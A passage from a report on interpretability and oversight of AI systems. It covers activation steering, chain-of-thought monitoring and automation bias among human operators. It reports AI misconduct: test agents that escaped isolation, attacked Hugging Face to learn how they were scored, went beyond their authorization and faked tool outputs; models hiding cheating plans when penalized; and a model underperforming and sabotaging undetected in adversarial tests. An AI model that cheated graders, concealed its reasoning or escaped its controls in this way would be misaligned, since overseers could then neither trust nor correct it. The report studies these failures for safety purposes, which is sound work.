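Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. English was the only one in which the average ordinary activation lay above the English limit. The cap would change the average activation in the other 30, most of all in languages with little text on the web. For people who use those languages, a cap intended for unusual cases would work much like an edit that is always on. The study measured only where the activations lie, so nobody knows yet whether the capped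 replies would be worse.

The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the limit does. In a test of one role-play jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the assistant role reduced harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high steering strengths, the English direction worked about as well as each language's own. An operator might therefore be able to use one direction for every language and set a separate limit for each.

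### Why a readable property can be hard to change

A direction that detects a property very well can still fail to change it when used for editing. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. It covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight copies of each from training step 1,000 to step 143,000.

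The models had to choose an answer in a fixed format. One group of tasks tested only this choice. The others added distracting cues, made the right answer conflict with a habit the model had learned, or included related but wrong patterns.

#### What the probes and the edits did

From step 1,000 onwards, linear probes could detect the property that determined the right answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on development data for every model size. The models took much longer to use this information in their answers. The largest model's answer scores had an AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000, little better than guessing, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

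Xun then added each probe's direction, with a length of 1, to the activations at the layer the probe read. The effect was the change in the right answer's logit relative to its closest rival. Random directions of the same length provided a comparison:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

A z between −2 and 2 counted as no effect. Of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, 43 showed no effect, four showed harm and one showed an improvement.

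Chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside that range. The improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, may well be one of these, since it had disappeared by step 16,000. The four harmful results are harder to attribute to chance because all occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The end of training matters most for deployed systems, and the edit had no effect at that point at any of the six sizes.

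Weak edits are unlikely to explain the lack of effect. In the finished 12-billion-parameter model, activations typically extended 2.16 along the probe's direction, so adding 1 was a substantial change. Edits of other strengths also had no effect in the 43 cases. The measurements for this model were too noisy to detect effects below about 0.03 logits, but an effect that small would raise the probability of choosing one of two equally likely answers from 50% to only about 51%.

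#### Why the two directions can differ

Xun suggests that later layers make little use of the part of the activation that the probe reads. A probe's weights may also point in a different direction from the change that the property makes to the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the property adds 1 to the first, while unrelated variation adds the same random amount to both. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the unrelated variation, so its weights are (1, −1). But the average difference between cases with and without the property is (1, 0). Adding a multiple of the probe's weights would therefore also change the second entry, which the property doesn't affect.

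#### How far the result carries

The Pythia models are small by current standards and were not trained as chat assistants, and the tasks were narrow. When Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open family, the pattern was the same but weaker. Xun's edits were also simpler than a cap, because they changed one layer along a probe's weights. Lu and colleagues changed many layers along a difference in means, which did alter the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter model.

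*Lagged Coupling* is therefore weak evidence that steering would fail in a large deployed model, but much better evidence that a high AUROC is a poor predictor of whether steering will work. An engineer has to test the edit itself and compare it with random edits of the same size.

#### A medical test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in a chat model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave it 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model pointed out 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

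This comparison exaggerates the gap. A physician wrote 132 of the hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The software that scored the model's answers also missed many valid warnings, and the model's measured catch rate rose to 73% with a better version.

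The researchers steered the model along the average difference between its internal states for hazards it had caught and those for hazards it had missed. At a strength of 1, this fixed five of the 79 misses and broke five of the 65 correct answers, about the same as steering along a random direction. At a strength of 10, it fixed 19 and broke four. This modest gain is uncertain because they computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on. Their comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, so an edit that made the model call everything a hazard would get a perfect score.

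Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Engineers could do this even if they can't change the property, as long as the probe can detect it.

### Suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that its named concepts contribute directly to the output, which should make them easier to edit than a direction found by a probe. The company's own results are encouraging but include few measurements of suppression alone.

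Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested adding concepts on 2,000 outputs, 20 for each of 100 concepts. Another language model scored how strongly each output expressed the concept and how good the text was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score by 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen gives only an example of suppression, in which the software sets a concept for tenancy law to zero in a reply about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

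Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a larger effect on safety, with harmful outputs falling from 80% to 29% on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The company used two edits together, suppressing the concepts active in harmful replies and copying in the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that". It does not report the number of prompts, any measure of fluency or the effect of suppression alone. It says the edits did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but it fine-tuned a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

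The test also covered only harmful prompts. Copying in a refusal every time would make the model refuse harmless questions too, so an operator would need a monitor to determine when to do it. With a good enough monitor, the system could return a fixed refusal without editing the activations.

An outside test found no benefit from editing concepts. Basu and colleagues gave Steerling-8B the same medical cases and changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The table shows the results for the 132 hazards in the physician's cases. The unedited model had caught 47 of these and missed 85.

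| Edit | Misses fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correctly detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Most of these changes may be due to chance rather than the edits. The model chose its words partly at random when its original answers were recorded. If each answer had been a random draw with a 36% chance of a warning, a second run with no edit would have fixed about 30 misses and broken about 30 correct answers. In addition, 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01, so setting most concepts to zero changes almost nothing.

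The model was also poorly suited to the task. Across all 400 cases, the unedited Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it had little medical judgement for an edit to bring out. The test is good evidence against using these edits to correct medical advice, but weaker evidence about using them to suppress a topic that the model handles well.

### When an edit is a usable safeguard

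Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so engineers can undo it immediately, for one request or for all. To use it as a safeguard, they also need a record of each edit and evidence about its side effects.

The log should include the version of the direction, the layers, the strength or limit, and how far the edit moved the activations. In the first example, the cap moved them by 0 for the ordinary reply and 2.6 for the bad one. If the cap suddenly starts acting on many more replies, the traffic or the model has probably changed.

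Tests for side effects should cover harmless requests, ordinary tasks and every language the service supports. As with a probe, engineers should use new cases and repeat the tests after each model update. When they amplify a concept, they should keep its strength within the values that occurred in training, a condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for valid edits.

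An edit can also mislead a monitor. Adding αv to an activation changes a linear probe's score by α(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector. If engineers steer a model away from deception along the direction a deception probe reads, the score falls whether or not the model has become more honest. A probe on a layer before the first edited one avoids this direct effect.

Guide Labs has begun to let users steer its chatbot. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes an invitation-only research preview of a chat service in which users can amplify or suppress concepts and compare the replies. In its example, suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" makes a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this gives more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring, but neutral wording in one description doesn't show that the chatbot would judge candidates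 fairly.

Clarity lets the user choose which edit to make, whereas a safeguard would have to apply edits automatically. Lu and colleagues describe using activation caps in production as an open challenge. Neither they nor Guide Labs says that such edits protect a system in public use.

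## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

A chain of thought is written in words, so a person or another language model can read it directly, whereas engineers using a probe or an edit have to work out what a list of numbers stands for. The text may show that an agent plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and why. Reading it works as a safeguard only if the model needs the text to do its reasoning and has not learned to write something misleading. Developers influence both conditions when they choose the model's architecture and training method.

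### Why some reasoning has to appear in words

A standard language model runs each token through its layers once, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can do a 50-step calculation without writing anything down, but a 1,000-step calculation takes at least 17 passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

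The argument does not apply to short calculations, which the model can do without writing anything. A model can also leave information it has recognized out of its written reasoning. For example, activation readouts showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test it never mentioned.

A looped transformer needs to write out less of its reasoning because it sends the activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. If the 60-layer model loops ten times, it can do 600 steps per token, and the long calculation needs only two forward passes.

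A more radical design has the model reason without words by feeding its last activation straight back into it. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, while an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Such a model could pass far more information between steps, but a monitor would have no text to read and would depend on probes and other activation readouts.

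### What happens when a grader sees the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader sees only the result, the reasoning affects the score only by helping the model reach that result, but if the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can raise its score by changing the reasoning alone.

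Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check another, o3-mini, for cheating on programming tasks. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing models whenever their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intent.

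An invented example shows why. Suppose passing a task earns 1 point, and a plan to cheat in the written reasoning costs 1 point.

| Kind of attempt | Chance of passing | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 90% | 1 | −0.1 |
| Cheating, with the plan left out | 90% | 0 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns 0.9 whether or not the model hides its plan, but with the penalty, hidden cheating earns the most. As with a penalty on a probe's score, the number of flags falls while the cheating continues. Rewarding good reasoning carries a similar risk, because a model can be rewarded for careful-sounding text that had little to do with its answer.

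For this reason, OpenAI avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to a company notice reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* (CoT stands for chain of thought). The notice also reports that graders accidentally received the reasoning during a limited part of some released models' training. OpenAI corrected the faulty reward signals and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A small effect could still have gone undetected, and the accident shows that developers have to check what their graders receive.

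Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give more guarded answers could also make its reasoning more guarded.

Researchers recognized early that changes in training or design could undo this safeguard. In mid-2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

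### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent deceived the user. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor and what it can read, as well as on the agent.

To measure how much the written reasoning helps a monitor, researchers need cases in which they know what the agent did. They can then compare a monitor that reads only actions with one that also reads the reasoning. One simple score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0. If the actions-only monitor catches 50% of bad cases and passes 96% of good ones, it scores 0.48. If the monitor that also reads the reasoning catches 80% and passes 95%, it scores 0.76, so the reasoning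 added 0.28.

OpenAI found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, as one would expect if more of their reasoning happens in the text. It also found that reinforcement learning at the scale used for leading models did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. However, an average over many tasks can hide a decline on the easier ones, which a model can complete with little written reasoning.

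Developers can use a smaller model that reasons at length in place of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can perform as well and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with 20 billion parameters that writes 8,000 tokens needs 3.2 × 10¹⁴, so the tax would be 60%. Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning about them also improved detection, and takes less computing.

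OpenAI later released data sets and code for these evaluations. It also added results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to the models' system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Some tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders can repeat only part of the suite.

A related property is controllability, which is how well a model can alter its written reasoning when it tries. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents low controllability as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what appears in its reasoning will find it hard to keep a harmful plan out.

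### What written reasoning explained about the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in environments that should have isolated them from each other and from the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and also to GPT-5.6 Sol.

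Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research conducted an investigation at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

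#### Why the agents kept going

The messages alone showed how the agents divided up the work, but the reasoning was more useful for explaining their motives. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, so their actions over the next few days would be puzzling without the reasoning. It shows that they expected the scoring software to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

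Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main goal for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though the investigators did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The readable reasoning narrowed the possible explanations but did not fully settle why the attackers joined.

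It also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

#### Causes that OpenAI could repair

OpenAI compared the message board with its test results and found that impossible tasks were an important cause. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

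The company also searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating and attempts to exploit the surrounding computer systems had become more common during training. Some of these attempts had earned rewards. In one run, agents sent unauthorized messages to each other about as often at the end as at the start, but serious cases, such as sharing data improperly, rose sharply. Engineers can use these findings to fix specific problems, including impossible tasks and rewards for breaking the rules.

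#### How far investigators could trust the record

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked a tool call's command or output. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is consistent with the faked tool calls only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

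The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the policy helped preserve the evidence. They also say the agents may have gotten the idea from the published description of ExploitGym.

The reasoning was candid partly because the agents were trying to fool automated graders and rarely tried to deceive people. Investigators would probably learn less from a model trying to hide its plans from them.

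Even candid reasoning was hard to use in such quantities. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and some passages were so terse that the investigators weren't sure what they meant. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits over six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

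The public has seen very little of this evidence. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's own report for including almost no excerpts.

### What monitoring caught at the time

Readable reasoning helped explain the attack but did not prevent it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on coding agents inside the company, not on research tests like this one. The automated alerts came from tools that monitor networks and servers.

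| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw unauthorized internet access | Agents continued to use improvised boards |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service | Responders found that someone had taken control of the service and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
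| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The last alert came eight days after the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face and six days after the attack there ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. In June, responders knew about both the test and the message board, so better detection alone might not have stopped the attack.

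*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. At that scale, even a very low false positive rate can produce more alerts than staff can check. But the incident is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion, since OpenAI had not made this kind of monitoring routine for research tests.

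OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. However, OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and the independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it improve its later searches for this kind of behaviour. If hindsight also improved the live monitor, its performance on this attack overstates how well it would detect a new one.

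### Wider monitoring of less informative reasoning

After the incident, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tool access. The monitors check reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting them. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

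Staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders in June would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

A monitor that reads one step at a time can miss a plan that develops over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected failures during internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions), and then restored limited use.

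#### Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring takes significant computing power, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

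Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the only cause of the fall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. Controllability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast, a news site. This rise is bad for monitoring because Astra can better control what its reasoning reveals, though Forkast calls it an improvement.

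*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes OpenAI's tests of Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results show that Astra can evade monitoring when asked to, but they don't measure how often it would do so unprompted.

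The company found no sign that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from layers, but a model that does more work per token can do harder tasks without writing its steps down.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of this improvement could be due to Astra revealing less there.

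A similar problem affects tests for what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI revised the card to stress that the tests measure only what appears in the chain of thought. A lower count could mean that the model thinks about graders less or just that it writes about them less.

#### Architecture and safety cases

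Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer. Forkast connects this design to less readable reasoning, but the experts in Fortune's article worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. To find out how much looping contributed to the decline in readability, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in the loop.

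Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose efficiency while its competitors do not.

Astra's results also make it harder to base a formal safety argument on written reasoning. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes that developers show both that a model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought and that monitoring can detect any dangerous capabilities the chain of thought makes possible. Looping could undermine the first claim by allowing the model to do more computation without writing it out. The undetected sabotage in OpenAI's adversarial tests is evidence against the second. OpenAI concludes that it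 needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

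## Explanations for operators, and what the rules require

Operators such as clinicians, pilots, loan officers and content moderators use AI systems that they did not build and can't repair. Engineers who open a readout usually know already that something has gone wrong, but operators usually don't, so an explanation has to help them notice a wrong output in time to act on it. Suppose a system recommends refusing a loan and gives a yearly income of €300 as the main reason. The loan officer can suspect a typing error and check the applicant's payslip. The explanation is no use after the refusal letter has gone out, and a vaguer one, such as "insufficient income", could make the mistake look reasonable.

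### Automation bias

People tend to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

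| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers often accepted a wrong suggestion with the image in front of them. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

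Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Physicians given a version with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given one without.

Automation bias also grows when an output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An explanation could therefore reduce the bias by pointing to something the operator can verify quickly, like the payslip. But it could also increase it by giving a wrong output a plausible justification.

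### Early experiments on transparency and errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested models simple enough for anyone to read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, which adds up weighted features such as floor area. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model had either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its weights.

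In the main design, two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than other participants did, and seeing the weights made people less likely to correct the bad ones.

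The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model's. Those who saw the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments, although comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence.

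Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people shown the AI's advice with explanations were right 74.6% of the time, and the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

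Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews, or answer law school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

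This can leave overall accuracy unchanged while making oversight worse. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that people always find the right answer when they override a wrong one.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% of 80 = 68 | 40% of 20 = 8 | 76 |
| With explanations | 90% of 80 = 72 | 20% of 20 = 4 | 76 |

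The team makes as many correct decisions as before but catches half as many of the AI's errors. A study that reports only overall accuracy would not show this change.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on a model with a systematic fault. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

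| AI support | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In this case the explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Even so, clinicians regained only about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points they had lost, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The trial therefore rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one.

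### Newer trials and wrong advice

Later experiments that measured average accuracy are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation too. With the explanation, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, also found a benefit when 4,302 people without medical training classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

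Other studies find almost no benefit from adding explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find that AI advice with an explanation helps people more than no advice, but only slightly more than the same advice without one. The pooled studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

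*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain in accuracy from explanations. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

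The figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion. The table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, counting only the top diagnosis for the list.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnosis and right explanation, followed | Right diagnosis but wrong explanation, followed | Wrong diagnosis and wrong explanation, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone, or with a brief explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
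| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without step-by-step reasoning. This rests on few cases, because GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the version. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they weren't checking it closely. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning arose because that version was right on 16 of the 20 cases and the plain version on 15. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases on which all versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning brought no significant improvement. An analysis of all cases that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning, so it may have some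 benefit beyond better advice.

The list of five diagnoses led to the worst results when the advice was wrong. Radiologists followed 80.0% of the wrong top diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation and 63.3% of those that came with a correct explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete, so physicians stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for wrong advice. People overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, the combined rate at which people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, but they did not help people tell the two apart.

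The effect may also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among those who do.

Newer trials have strengthened the case that explanations can raise average accuracy, but they have not overturned the earlier finding on wrong advice, and some could not have. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a trial in which the AI's advice was always correct, so there were no errors to catch.

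Most of these experiments also used written cases in a single session. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that test how people learn from feedback. A clinician who used the same kind of explanation for a year, and found out which patients the system had misdiagnosed, might get better at interpreting the explanations.

### Directing attention to doubtful cases

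Operators may benefit more from a warning about a particular case than from an account of the model's reasoning. The warning message about unusual apartments, for example, showed participants where to look without explaining how the model worked.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning with 72 physicians trained in AI. They judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light and averaged across three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects.

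A built-in monitor could supply a similar signal, for instance by flagging cases that differ from the model's training data. The signal has to be reliable when the main system fails, because marking a wrong output as safe gives the operator another reason to accept it. A probe's confidence would be a poor signal without further testing, since it can stay high after the probe's accuracy has fallen sharply.

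### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk uses. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Three articles require providers of high-risk systems to address interpretability in the design.

| Article | What the system must allow | A built-in feature that could help | What the article leaves open |
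|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic recording of events throughout its life | Logs of monitor scores, thresholds and versions | Whether to record internal readings |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions on its capabilities and limits | Contributions of named variables | The kind of explanation, and how well users must understand it |
| 14 | People can oversee it effectively, notice anomalies, and override or stop it | Warnings about doubtful cases, and a stop control | The share of errors people must catch, and how quickly |

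Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, because planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

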